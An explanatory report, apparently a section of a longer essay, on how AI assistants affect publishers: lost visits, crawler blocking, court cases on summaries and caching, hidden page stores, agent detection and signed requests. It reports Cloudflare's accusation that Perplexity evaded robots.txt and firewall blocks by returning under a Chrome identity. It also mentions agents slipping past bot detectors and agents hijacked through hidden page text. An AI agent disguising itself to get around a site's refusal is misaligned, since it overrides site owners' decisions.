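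Another way to estimate lost visits is to count the pages an assistant reads per question. If it reads five pages and a person would have opened one or two, each fetch represents about 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3 of a human visit. A thousand fetches of the review would then represent 300 lost visits, or 75 if the assistant reads twenty pages per question, before subtracting the people who click through. An assistant that reads more pages therefore displaces fewer visits per fetch, although it puts more load on the sites' servers. If users paste in the review's address themselves, most of them would probably have read it otherwise, so the number of lost visits is much closer to 1,000.

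A search summary leaves the publisher better off than this. At Pew's rate for pages without summaries, 1,000 searches would lead to 150 clicks. If a summary removes 39.8% of those clicks, about 90 remain, and the sites together lose roughly $1.20. The two percentages come from different groups of people, so this estimate only indicates scale.

The value of a visit also changes. Publishers' requests for advertisements fell by up to 40% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Digiday's *Publisher ad supply fell by up to 40% in Q2*, but spending fell less because the price per impression rose. Multiplying lost visits by last year's price would therefore overstate the damage to publishers as a group. For sites that depend on more than advertising, two cents a visit is too low. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that Wikipedia's owner finds donors among the site's visitors,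 and news sites find subscribers the same way. If one visitor in a thousand takes out a $50 subscription, that adds five cents to the average value of a visit and makes the 300 visits worth $21.

### Visits and sales that the sum leaves out

Developers can reply that assistants also create visits. An assistant might send a small appliance-repair blog, listed on Google's fifth page, a reader it would never otherwise have had. But the available evidence is not very encouraging. In TollBit's 2025 data, 45% of visitors from AI apps went to national news sites, compared with 22% of Google's visitors to the same group of sites, and the browsing study by Padilla and colleagues found that smaller sites lost out.

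The people who do click may also be worth more to the site. Somebody who has read the answer and still wants the review may be close to buying. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* makes a similar claim about its summaries and describes total clicks to websites as "relatively stable". But Google published no data with either claim, as Engadget's *Actually, AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* pointed out. Agarwal and Sen later tested the idea by comparing clicks made with and without summaries. They found no measurable difference in how long people stayed, how often they left immediately or how often they went back to searching, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

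That result is about search, and visitors from chatbots could be different. If a publisher loses 300 visits and gains ten referred ones, it breaks even only if each referred visitor is worth thirty ordinary ones, or 60 cents. Display advertising won't pay that much, but affiliate links might, since one $30 commission for every fifty visitors comes to 60 cents per visitor.

Shops earn from sales rather than page views, so they may gain from an agent that orders the 12-pack of batteries. Akamai reports that travel companies have responded well to agents, but warns that retailers may miss the chance to sell extras, because the customer never sees the charger next to the batteries. A public service may benefit even more. A council publishes its recycling dates so that residents put the right bin out, and an assistant that gives them the date serves that purpose. However, the council cannot notice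 or correct a wrong answer, because the resident never reaches its site.

Some publishers no longer count on clicks. Digiday's *AI visibility is no longer about referral traffic* describes them treating assistants as a form of distribution and wanting citations and payment in return. Similarly, PPC Land reported that Cloudflare has moved from charging AI companies for each crawl to paying publishers when an answer uses their content. In the example with 300 likely visitors, a payment of 0.58 cents per answer would make up the loss.

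### The cost of blocking AI crawlers

A publisher that concludes it is losing readers to AI summaries might use robots.txt to ask AI companies not to crawl its site. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that traffic to newspapers that did this fell by about 7% within six weeks.

Zhao and Berman, of Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, examined 30 large newspaper sites. About three-quarters of them disallowed AI crawlers at some point, starting in mid-2023. Because the newspapers did so in different weeks, Zhao and Berman could compare each one's change in traffic with the change at newspapers that hadn't yet blocked crawlers. If a newspaper's visits fell by 9% while the others' fell by 2%, this method would attribute roughly 7 percentage points of the drop to the block. It assumes that traffic in the two groups would have followed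 the same trend without the block, and the trends were roughly parallel in the weeks before blocking.

They repeated the comparison with three sources of traffic data. The table converts their estimates to percentages and gives the range of effects each estimate allows for.

| Data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, all visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, all visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
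| Comscore, a panel of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore row matters because it counts only people, whereas a fall in total visits could just mean that the blocked crawlers had stopped coming. The range for the Comscore estimate includes no change, so PPC Land overstated the result when it wrote that the decline was visible in the human panel. Zhao and Berman also tried two other statistical methods on the panel, which gave a clear fall of about 6% and an uncertain one of about 2%.

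The effect also seems limited. After about 20 weeks, the estimates were still negative but no longer distinguishable from zero. When the researchers extended the study to 500 news sites, they found a fall among the top 50, a smaller and uncertain one among the next 50, and none among the rest.

It isn't obvious why blocking a crawler would drive readers away. Few people were clicking through from chatbots at the time, so lost referrals can't explain much of the drop. Zhao and Berman think it more likely that chatbots mentioned newspapers less often if they had blocked crawlers, and that fewer people then thought of going to those sites directly. That would have to happen quickly, even though blocking a training crawler removes nothing from a model already in use.

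The study concerns crawlers, and its main analysis stops in May 2024, before Google introduced its summaries in the United States. When a site blocks ChatGPT-User, it refuses one person's request for one page and might lose a mention in the answer that person receives. The study doesn't show whether the site would also lose 7% of its traffic. Still, the result gives publishers a reason to try a block on part of a site before applying it everywhere.

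### Courts on whether a summary replaces the original

Some publishers have sued, but copyright law protects how something is written, not the facts it reports. If a reviewer measures a dishwasher at 42 decibels, anyone may repeat the number. An AI answer can therefore draw away all of the review's readers without copying anything the law protects.

American judges have nevertheless allowed claims over summaries to go ahead. In October 2025, a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, refused to dismiss a claim by George R.R. Martin and other authors over ChatGPT's output, which included a summary of *A Game of Thrones*. A novelist invents the plot and characters, so a detailed summary can copy protected material in a way that a noise measurement can't. The following month, another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, let a group of news publishers pursue the AI company Cohere over what they called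 "substitutive summaries". She found it plausible that the examples in their complaint copied the articles' expression and structure as well as their facts. Neither judge was deciding whether a summary had infringed copyright, only whether the claims could proceed.

In 2013, a New York court considered click-through rates as evidence in the Associated Press's lawsuit against Meltwater, a monitoring service. Meltwater sent its clients excerpts from news articles that matched their search terms, with links to the full text. It argued that it led people to the news, as a search engine does. But clients had clicked through to the articles in the case only about 0.08% of the time, and the court concluded that the service was a substitute for the articles. It rejected Meltwater's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A publisher could make the same argument with TollBit's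 figures, although Meltwater copied sentences word for word and an assistant usually paraphrases.

The website Perlentaucher published short, human-written digests of newspapers' book reviews, and two of the newspapers sued. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that summarising a review in one's own words is generally lawful, even if the summary competes with the original, and that the outcome depends on how much of the reviewer's distinctive phrasing the summary reuses. A Frankfurt court then found that some of the digests had reused too much. By that standard, an assistant's three plain sentences about a dishwasher would probably be lawful.

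European Union law gives press publishers an additional right over the online use of their articles, but the right doesn't cover links, very short extracts or bare facts. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how that right applies to a chatbot. The case, *Like Company v Google*, began when Google's chatbot summarised an article about a singer's plan to keep dolphins beside Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether a chatbot's provider is responsible for reproducing a publisher's text when a user's prompt refers to that text.

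A Munich court ruled against OpenAI on a similar question in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced well-known German lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for those answers. The lyrics came from the model's training, so a developer could argue that the ruling doesn't apply when the text comes from a page the user asked the model to read.

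## What is stored and reused after the visit

A browser usually keeps a copy of a page so that it loads faster the next time the same person visits. An AI service may also keep a copy, and can use it to answer other people. One fetch in a site's log may then correspond to many people's questions, and the site may be unable to correct or withdraw the copy used to answer them.

### Private and shared caches

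A cache is a store of pages and files that software has already received. The internet standard *HTTP Caching*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, distinguishes two kinds. A *private cache* serves a single user and is often part of a browser. A *shared cache* stores pages for reuse by more than one user, usually on a server between the users and the site.

A site controls both by attaching instructions to the pages it sends. The line `Cache-Control: max-age=600` makes a copy *fresh* for 600 seconds, and during that time a cache may reuse it without contacting the site. After that the cache normally has to ask whether the page has changed. If it hasn't, the site sends a very short reply and the cache carries on using its copy. Other instructions are stricter:

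- `private` keeps a page out of shared caches but lets the user's browser store it.
- `no-cache` lets a cache keep the page, but only if it checks with the site before every reuse.
- `no-store` forbids any cache to keep the page.

Many sites set no lifetime for cached copies of their pages, so a cache may estimate one, typically a tenth of the time since the page last changed. If a page last changed ten days ago, the cache might reuse its copy for a day without checking for a newer version.

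Fielding and colleagues treat reuse as desirable, and as the default where nothing forbids it. They also say a cache can combine several users' requests into one, which reduces the load on the site's server. A developer can therefore fairly say that the web's own standards allow shared copies. But the same standard requires a cache to obey the site's instructions. An AI company might argue that its store isn't a cache in this sense, because it uses the copy to write answers instead of passing the page on. That would free the company from the instructions, but it could then no longer defend its store by comparing it to ordinary caching.

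### What an AI service can keep

| Copy | Who can benefit from it later | What decides how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's private cache | The same user | The site's instructions, disk space and the user |
| AI service's shared cache | Any user of the service | The company |
| Search index | Any user whose question matches the page | The company |
| Conversation record | The user who asked | The company's terms and the user |
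| Screenshots or page text from a local browser agent | The user, and the company if its terms allow | The company's terms and the user's settings |
| Training data | Users of later models | The company |

A search index is a database for finding pages. To build one, a company may split each page into passages and store an *embedding* of each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software can then match a passage to a question that uses different words. The conversation record contains the question and the answer. It may also contain text from the page, so that the model can use it again if the user asks a follow-up question.

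Training is the hardest use to reverse. A company can delete a page from its training data, but that doesn't change models already trained on the page.

A local browser agent may leave page data in several places, because the user's browser keeps its usual private copy and the AI company receives screenshots or text from the page. The site's operator cannot tell that a second copy left the user's computer.

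### One article and 100 users

Suppose 100 people ask about the same news article within an hour, one every 36 seconds. The newspaper gives the page a ten-minute lifetime, and 25 minutes into the hour it corrects a mistake in the article. 42 people ask before the correction and 58 after it.

| How people get the article | Requests to the site | People served the old version after the correction |
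|---|---|---|
| 100 browsers | 100 | 0 |
| AI service without a cache | 100 | 0 |
| AI service whose shared cache follows the ten-minute lifetime | 6 | 9 |
| AI service whose shared cache doesn't check again | 1 | 58 |

The browsers make 100 requests because each private copy serves only its own user. In the last row, the service fetches the article for the first person and answers the other 99 from its copy.

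The newspaper first loses track of how many people it has informed, because its log shows one fetch for 100 people. If it charged AI companies half a cent per fetch, it would receive half a cent instead of 50 cents.

Withdrawn articles are a bigger problem than corrected ones. If the newspaper takes the article down because the story was false, new readers can no longer open it in a browser, although old copies may remain on some of the 100 computers for a while. But the company can use a shared copy to answer new people's questions for as long as it keeps that copy.

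The newspaper does gain from a shared cache, which removes between 94% and 99% of the load in this example. It loses no advertising income, because 99 more visits from a text fetcher would have earned none. The council with the recycling dates might welcome the arrangement, provided the service checked for changes. Even with a shared cache, the developer could report to each site how many answers had used its page.

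### What the companies say and what they store

In its reply to Cloudflare, Perplexity promised not to store fetched pages or train on them, and made a similar claim about "all other agentic AI platforms".

OpenAI's documentation contradicts the wider claim. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a form of ChatGPT search, available to some organisations, that works entirely from stored pages. The copies may be older than the live pages, and OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular address. The results may not include the time of capture, so OpenAI advises against using them to prove what a page said at a given moment. Programmers who build on OpenAI's models can choose the same stored-only mode, though live access is the default.

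Even with live access switched on, a question may not lead to a new visit. Berry (2025), in *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, describes a way to test this:

1. Ask for a summary of a page in stored-only mode. If the model can't read the page, OpenAI has no usable copy.
2. Ask again with live access, and look for ChatGPT-User in the site's log.
3. Wait a few minutes and return to stored-only mode. If the model can now read the page, the live fetch has probably put it in the store.
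4. Ask once more with live access. If ChatGPT-User doesn't appear in the log, the answer came from the copy.

Berry concluded from dozens of tests that pages fetched by ChatGPT-User enter the store, though not every visit leads to a copy. Some pages remained readable after more than 30 days, and popular news stories appeared within hours. OpenAI's support staff reportedly explained that the system caches pages so that ChatGPT-User doesn't keep requesting the same address, as in the 100-user example. Berry's company sells tools for tracking AI search. A stricter test would use two accounts to check directly whether one user's fetch supplies another user's answer.

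In July 2026 the consultancy Resoneo found similar evidence in a larger study of 1,200 ChatGPT answers and 26,900 pages. Resoneo identified an index for discovering pages, a cache of full copies of pages ChatGPT had fetched, and a small set of pages that ChatGPT opened live, according to a Search Engine Land article by Resoneo's co-founder, *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack*. A licensing deal didn't seem to bring fresher copies. Search Engine Journal reported that in OpenAI's own index, Resoneo found the same format, length and freshness for OpenAI's partners as for everyone else.

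Speed is one reason to store pages in advance. Peec AI's *ChatGPT caches pages instead of fetching them live* cites a finding that 58% of web pages take longer than 0.8 seconds to load, a delay that adds up when an assistant reads several. A Peec researcher published a test site with a billion pages. By early September 2026, ChatGPT had crawled 6 million of them and was continuing at 35,000 requests an hour. No user could have asked for most of those pages, so this was ordinary crawling, but ChatGPT may later use the copies to answer users' questions without visiting the site.

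Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, has an operation called "Fetch" that can return a page without contacting the website. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that Fetch retrieves pages by default from a snapshot of the web on Amazon's own servers. A developer who relies on the comparison with a browser should be able to say how often its agent's fetches contact the website itself.

According to *The EU's First AI Copyright Showdown* (Galea, 2025), Google has argued in court that its chatbot doesn't store copies of the data it collects, but converts the data into tokens and processes them to predict text. Tokens are numbered fragments of text, and a program can usually turn a sequence of them back into the original words. So conversion into tokens doesn't by itself show that no copy remains. Whether one does depends on whether Google keeps the token sequence for each page or only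 the model trained on those sequences.

### Retention and training

OpenAI promises not to train its main models on data from OAI-AdsBot, which checks pages that advertisers submit. It makes no such promise in its entry for ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users. This omission doesn't show that OpenAI trains on those pages, but a site operator can't cite the entry as a commitment not to.

Pages can also enter training data through the user's conversations. Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, users chose whether the company could train on their chats. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the chats for up to five years. Otherwise, its existing 30-day retention period applied. Business customers usually have separate terms, so the type of account may determine how long a company keeps an article and whether it trains on it.

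With a local browser agent, a user's choice about training can cover pages that belong to somebody else. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it said it would not train on the pages people browsed unless they opted in, and that even then it would leave out pages from sites that had disallowed GPTBot. This rule is sensible because it lets users decide about their own data without overriding a site's decision about its content. Perplexity's promise about fetched pages doesn't obviously cover everything Comet reads, such as the shopping histories in Amazon's complaint.

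Outsiders can check only part of what is stored and reused. A site operator can see in the log whether a fetch arrived, and can change a number on a page to find out whether an assistant is still using the old version. Nobody outside the AI company can confirm that it has deleted a page, a screenshot or a chat. If a later model repeats an unusual sentence from the page, the operator can't tell whether the sentence came from a crawl, a user's fetch or a copy on another site. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) makes the same complaint about enforcing publishers' rights, and argues that a lack of evidence of use doesn't prove that the work wasn't used.

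### Search engines and content delivery networks

Developers can reply that shared copies are nothing new. Search Engine Roundtable noted in its report on OpenAI's store that all search engines keep copies of pages. Many sites also use a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that keeps copies of their pages on servers around the world. When 100 people open an article in their browsers, the network may request it once from the newspaper's server and serve the other 99 from its copy, as the AI service did.

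But because the newspaper hired the network, it can set how long copies last, delete one within seconds of a correction, and see all 100 requests in the network's reports. The page's scripts also run in 100 browsers, so the advertising and readership counts are unaffected. An AI service could offer similar controls, but a site has no contract that entitles it to them.

Search engines are a better precedent for the developers, since sites don't hire search engines either. For years Google let people open its stored copy of a page through a "cached" link in the results, a feature it dropped in 2024. Sites could prevent this with a `noarchive` tag, and they can still use a `noindex` tag to keep a page out of the results. The writer Blake Field sued Google over its cached copies, and a federal court in Nevada ruled for Google in *Field v. Google* (2006). Field had known about the `noarchive`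 tag and chosen not to use it, which the court treated as permission.

That reasoning helps an AI company only if sites have a control that works. OpenAI lets sites disallow OAI-SearchBot, and says its search results can take about 24 hours to adjust. The site then disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, though links to it may still appear. But if Berry is right that ChatGPT-User also adds pages to the store, an operator can't reliably keep pages out through robots.txt, because OpenAI says the file may not apply to that program. Adjusting search results also doesn't commit OpenAI to deleting the stored copy.

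### European law on copies made by browsing

EU copyright law covers even temporary copies, so in principle loading a web page requires permission or an exception. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd and Others* (2014), usually called *Meltwater* after the media monitoring service involved. The Newspaper Licensing Agency, which licenses British newspapers, argued that Meltwater's customers needed a licence just to read its reports online, because their computers copied the reports onto the screen and into the browser's cache.

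A copy falls under the exception for temporary copies if it meets five conditions:

1. It is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its only purpose is to enable a lawful use of the work, or its transmission between other parties by an intermediary.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

The Court of Justice held that browsing copies qualify for the copyright exception for temporary copies. A browser makes them automatically, and new material normally replaces the cached copies over time. The ruling covers reading, not downloading or printing. William Fry's *Online Browsing Doesn’t Infringe Copyright Law* (2014) explains that the website must also have had permission to show the material.

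A local browser agent's private cache should qualify as easily as any other browser's. There is also a reasonable case for a text fetcher that holds a page for a few seconds, answers one person and deletes the text. It is much harder to argue that a shared cache qualifies. A copy that remains usable after 30 days isn't obviously transient, nor is it clearly incidental to the first user's request, since the company keeps it to answer later users. Such copies also seem to have economic value of their own, because organisations choose OpenAI's stored-only search to avoid live access.

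The company could try to qualify as an intermediary instead. According to the preamble of the directive behind the exception, intermediaries can cache information provided they don't modify it or interfere with accepted ways of measuring its use. A content delivery network can meet both conditions, but an AI service gives the user a different text and doesn't run the publisher's counting script.

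### The Advocate General's opinion on Gemini

The Court of Justice hasn't yet ruled on copies made to answer a chatbot's user, but one of its advisers, Advocate General Szpunar, gave his view on 3 November in *Like Company v Google* (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The claim is based on the press publishers' right, not on copyright in the articles themselves.

According to *AI And Copyright* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hannes Snellman, Szpunar distinguishes the technical copies a chatbot makes when it retrieves an article from the answer it gives. He thinks the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining generally permits training unless the publisher has opted out, but that it doesn't cover the retrieval process in this case. The exception for temporary copies might, but without the publisher's permission the service needs both lawful access to the article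 and a lawful use for it. The service loses that exception if it gets around a paywall or an effective block on scraping, or if its answer follows the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original.

The requirements to enter lawfully and to put the facts in one's own words don't cover how long a company keeps the copy. Since the exception covers only temporary copies, meeting both requirements wouldn't be enough for a developer to defend a permanent store.

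The number of users matters more for a second right, the right to make an article available to the public. One answer that copies too closely wouldn't normally infringe it, but repeated answers of that kind could. If a stored article led to the same close paraphrase for all 100 people, the publisher would have a stronger claim than over one such answer. The provider would be responsible if such copying were part of its business model or if it hadn't taken credible measures against it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*.

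Like Company will probably find its own example hard to use. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini's summary described a dolphin pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, but none of these measurements appeared in the article. Szpunar didn't think the summary kept enough of the article's expression to infringe, and thought Google seemed to have suitable safeguards. But he rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them.

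The opinion doesn't bind the court, but the court follows its advisers in most cases and will rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). If the judges agree with Szpunar, publishers will have a legal reason to use paywalls and effective blocks, because a service that got past one could no longer rely on the exception. Szpunar also acknowledged that blocking scraping bots can make a publisher harder to find in search engines.

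## Whether a site can tell an agent from a person, and what it can do

Szpunar's opinion would give publishers a legal reason to block AI services, but a site can only block an agent it recognises. Its operator has four kinds of evidence about a visitor: the name in the user-agent string, the network address, a cryptographic signature if the software sends one, and behaviour. Behaviour here includes the technical details a browser reveals when it runs a page's scripts, such as its screen size and fonts.

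### What each kind of agent gives away

| Evidence | User-triggered fetcher | Hosted browser agent | Local browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Usually the company's own, such as ChatGPT-User | Usually an ordinary browser's | Usually Chrome's |
| Network address | Usually the company's | A data centre's or a rented home connection's | The user's |
| Signature | From some companies | From some companies | Usually none |
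| Behaviour | Runs no scripts | Runs scripts on a company's standard machine | Runs scripts in the user's browser, but clicks and types like a program |

Fetchers are usually the easiest to recognise. Anyone can copy the name ChatGPT-User, but a site's operator can check whether the request came from an address OpenAI has published. Fetchers also behave differently from browsers. Chen, Canini and colleagues sent AI services to test pages between September and November 2026 and saw no sign that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, the maker of Grok, ran a page's scripts (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026).

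xAI's fetcher was much harder to identify. It sent the strings of ordinary Mac browsers from more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100 requests only 38 came from hosting companies. The researchers knew that the requests were xAI's because they had put a tag for each service in the page addresses. An ordinary site has no such tag to look for.

Hosted browser agents vary as much. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's agent always arrived from one company's network, with a screen size that no other visitor in the study had. Two other hosted agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, mostly arrived through home internet connections in the United States. A lookup service labelled only 1% to 2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses.

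A local browser agent such as Perplexity's Comet visits a site from the user's own IP address, with the user's login and, as TollBit observed in 2025, a Chrome user-agent string. To tell the agent from a person, the site has to rely on what the visitor does after the page loads.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity in August 2025 began with customer complaints. The customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared programs, but Perplexity could still describe their pages. To investigate, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It disallowed all automated visitors in robots.txt, added firewall rules against the two programs, and asked Perplexity about the sites.

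Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked the declared software, more requests arrived under a Chrome user-agent string from addresses outside the ranges Perplexity publishes. It matched these requests to similar traffic on tens of thousands of other domains. It estimated that traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

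ChatGPT's fetcher obeyed robots.txt in the same test. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and showed the fetcher a block page instead, it also stopped, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under another name.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. It said the millions of daily requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and that Perplexity made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If so, Perplexity accounted for at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare had blamed on it.

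That is a serious challenge to the daily total. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, said only that it had used machine learning and network signals to link the requests. But Perplexity didn't explain in its reply how it could describe new sites that nobody else had reason to know about. And if a site refuses Perplexity, and Perplexity then visits with a browser that identifies itself as Chrome, it matters little to the site whether Perplexity owns or rents that browser.

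OpenAI's good result may also be out of date. Chen and colleagues saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User in late 2026, whereas Anthropic's fetcher had read the file in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Their test sites allowed every crawler, so ChatGPT-User broke no rule there. But a fetcher that doesn't read the file can't follow its rules unless it gets them some other way.

### How well detectors work

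Researchers can accurately separate agents from people in the laboratory. Fayolle and colleagues trained software to identify the tool or person behind each visit to their test sites. Using only network addresses, it was right 60% of the time. Browser details raised this to 93%, and all the evidence combined raised it to 99%. However, the human visits came from the researchers' own two laptops, while a real site's readers use thousands of devices.

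Behaviour is the best clue to a local agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browser agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The students moved the mouse along a path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. Agents also pasted text or typed it much faster than a person could. A classifier trained on such behaviour scored above 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses visits or mislabels them.

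When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a kind of task that was not in its training data, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding details of the browser brought it back to at least 0.93. But the combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, and by then an agent checking one price may have left.

Some detectors miss agents because they have only two categories, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors on visits by Claude driving Chrome in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* Three each classified between 30% and 39% of the visits as human, while the fourth caught every one. With a third category for agents, every model they tested caught all the visits. These results may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the people were solving puzzles while the agents were doing other tasks.

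The tools that sites can switch on today have done worse. When Wang and colleagues enabled Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, only one of the seven agents, Meta's Manus, failed to complete the tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so the controls probably recognised it because it identified itself. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Claude in Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw could get past every defence, including puzzles meant to keep programs out. But some agents' stealth settings made them easier to detect.

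### What a false alarm costs

None of these studies measured how often a detector flags people on a working website, and an operator needs that figure to judge whether it can safely block what the detector flags. Suppose a site receives 100 agent visits and 3,100 human ones, the ratio of AI bot visits to human visits that TollBit found in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Suppose also, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people.

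The detector flags 90 agents and 62 people (2% of 3,100). So although it is right about 98% of people, 41% of the 152 visitors it would turn away are human.

| Agent visits | Human visits | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of those flagged who are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,100 | 2% | 90 | 62 | 41% |
| 100 | 3,100 | 0.2% | 90 | About 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 3,100 | 2% | 9 | 62 | 87% |
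| 1,000 | 3,100 | 2% | 900 | 62 | 6% |

The row with ten agents may be closest to the problem of local agents. TollBit's count covers AI bots of all kinds, including many that announce themselves, which a site can identify without a detector. The remaining agents are probably a much smaller group, but traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose by 7,851% in a year, according to figures from the security company HUMAN reported by Fortune (2026). If that growth continues, the same detector will be right more often about the visitors it flags.

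False alarms could affect disabled people more than others. Someone who navigates by keyboard because they can't use a mouse produces no mouse path, and a password manager fills in a form at once, so a detector that relies on these signs could mistake people for agents. Asking flagged visitors for confirmation is therefore safer than refusing them, although every extra puzzle drives some people away.

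### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

Sites would need to guess much less if agents identified themselves. In the complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that it needs to know when an agent is using a customer's account because criminals can hijack agents with hidden text on a page. A shop that knew an agent was placing a large order could, for example, ask the customer to approve it.

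Rescorla doubts that security alone explains Amazon's lawsuit. He points out that every browser has flaws and wonders whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix theirs. A label wouldn't stop criminals who write their own software, but it would help in the case Amazon describes, because an agent that labels itself would keep its label after an attacker took control of it.

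Publishers want agents to be labeled so that they can count their human readers and sell advertising honestly. TollBit expects undisclosed agents to make human audiences appear to grow, until advertisers stop trusting the numbers. It wants the law to require every autonomous visitor to identify itself. This would also help TollBit's business, which is charging those visitors. A site that wants to refuse agents can't do so fairly unless it knows which visitors are agents.

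Defenders of undisclosed agents answer that browsers have misidentified themselves for almost as long as sites have checked their names. In the 1990s, some sites sent their more elaborate pages only to Netscape's browser, which identified itself as "Mozilla". Microsoft therefore put "Mozilla" in Internet Explorer's user-agent string so that its users would get those pages too. Later browsers copied terms from each successful predecessor, and Chrome's string now contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit", "Gecko" and "Safari" as well as its own name.

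Many sites still search the user-agent string for a familiar word, so Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's. Rescorla thinks Comet sends Chrome's string for the same reason.

The defenders' other objection is that disclosure leads to blocking, and the test of Cloudflare's free controls supports this. Manus apparently identified itself as an agent, and it was the only one that couldn't finish its tasks, while six others could. The risk of blocking is greater when the site competes with the agent. Amazon has its own shopping agent, so requiring Comet to identify itself would also help Amazon block a rival.

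The history justifies Comet's use of Chrome's name better than it justifies hiding when the Assistant is active. Vivaldi copies Chrome's user-agent string so that pages work for the person using it. Comet could keep the string for the same purpose and add a word whenever the Assistant takes over, much as Chrome's string already contains several names. Perplexity must be leaving the word out because sites might refuse the Assistant, which is a real risk but not a compatibility problem.

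An agent's use of a browser's name is weak evidence of deception. The evidence is much stronger if the agent identifies itself, is refused, and then returns under a different name, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. The history of browser strings does not justify that change of name.

### Signed requests

A signed request lets a company prove that its software sent the request. The main system, Web Bot Auth, works in four steps:

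1. The company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes on its own website.
2. Its software uses the private key to sign parts of each request.
3. The request carries the signature and the location of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.

Anyone can type the name of ChatGPT's agent into a user-agent string, but only someone with OpenAI's private key can produce its signature. A valid signature also shows that nobody changed the signed parts of the request on the way.

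By late 2026, Google, Shopify, OpenAI and Amazon had started to use the system, according to CHEQ, which sells bot detection. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Amazon lets customers of its hosted browser for agents sign theirs. Google began in June but is introducing signatures gradually, so it still advises sites to check addresses and user-agent strings, according to TechWyse. The standard is unfinished. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group adopted its first draft in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*.

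Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is an agent or a person. Wang and colleagues list Comet, Browser Use, Skyvern and OpenAI's Atlas browser among the agents that didn't sign their requests. A site that refused every unsigned request would refuse almost all its human readers, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests either.

DataDome, another detection company, says a valid signature identifies the AI platform. It does not identify the user or show that a user asked for the page. OpenAI's software could attach the same valid signature when fetching a page for OpenAI's own purposes. A site can use the signature to find out whom to complain to, but the signature isn't enough to decide whether the visit should be treated like one from a browser.

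Sometimes the signature doesn't identify the company that built the agent. In Cloudflare's "signed agents" programme, the platform hosting the browser signs the requests, while the platform's customers direct the agents. A platform may have thousands of customers, some of them careless, so Cloudflare has proposed that requests also name the operator the platform is acting for. A site could then allow one operator and refuse another.

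This system is harder to apply to local agents. If every copy of a browser contained the developer's private key, somebody would soon extract it and sign whatever they liked. The browser could instead ask the developer's servers to sign each request, but the developer might then learn of every page the agent visited. A separate key for each user would avoid both problems but give sites a new way to track people.

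Rescorla worries more broadly about systems that require software to prove what it is. If sites demanded such proof from everyone, they could shut out any browser they hadn't approved, and people would no longer be free to choose their own. Cloudflare concedes part of this point, writing that its scheme may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable".

### Asking agents to stay away or slow down

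The easiest step for a site operator is to add a rule to robots.txt, but AI companies disagree about whether such rules apply to pages fetched at a user's request. TollBit's figures show how often AI bots fetch pages that robots.txt disallows.

| Period | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 3.3% | All AI bot requests |
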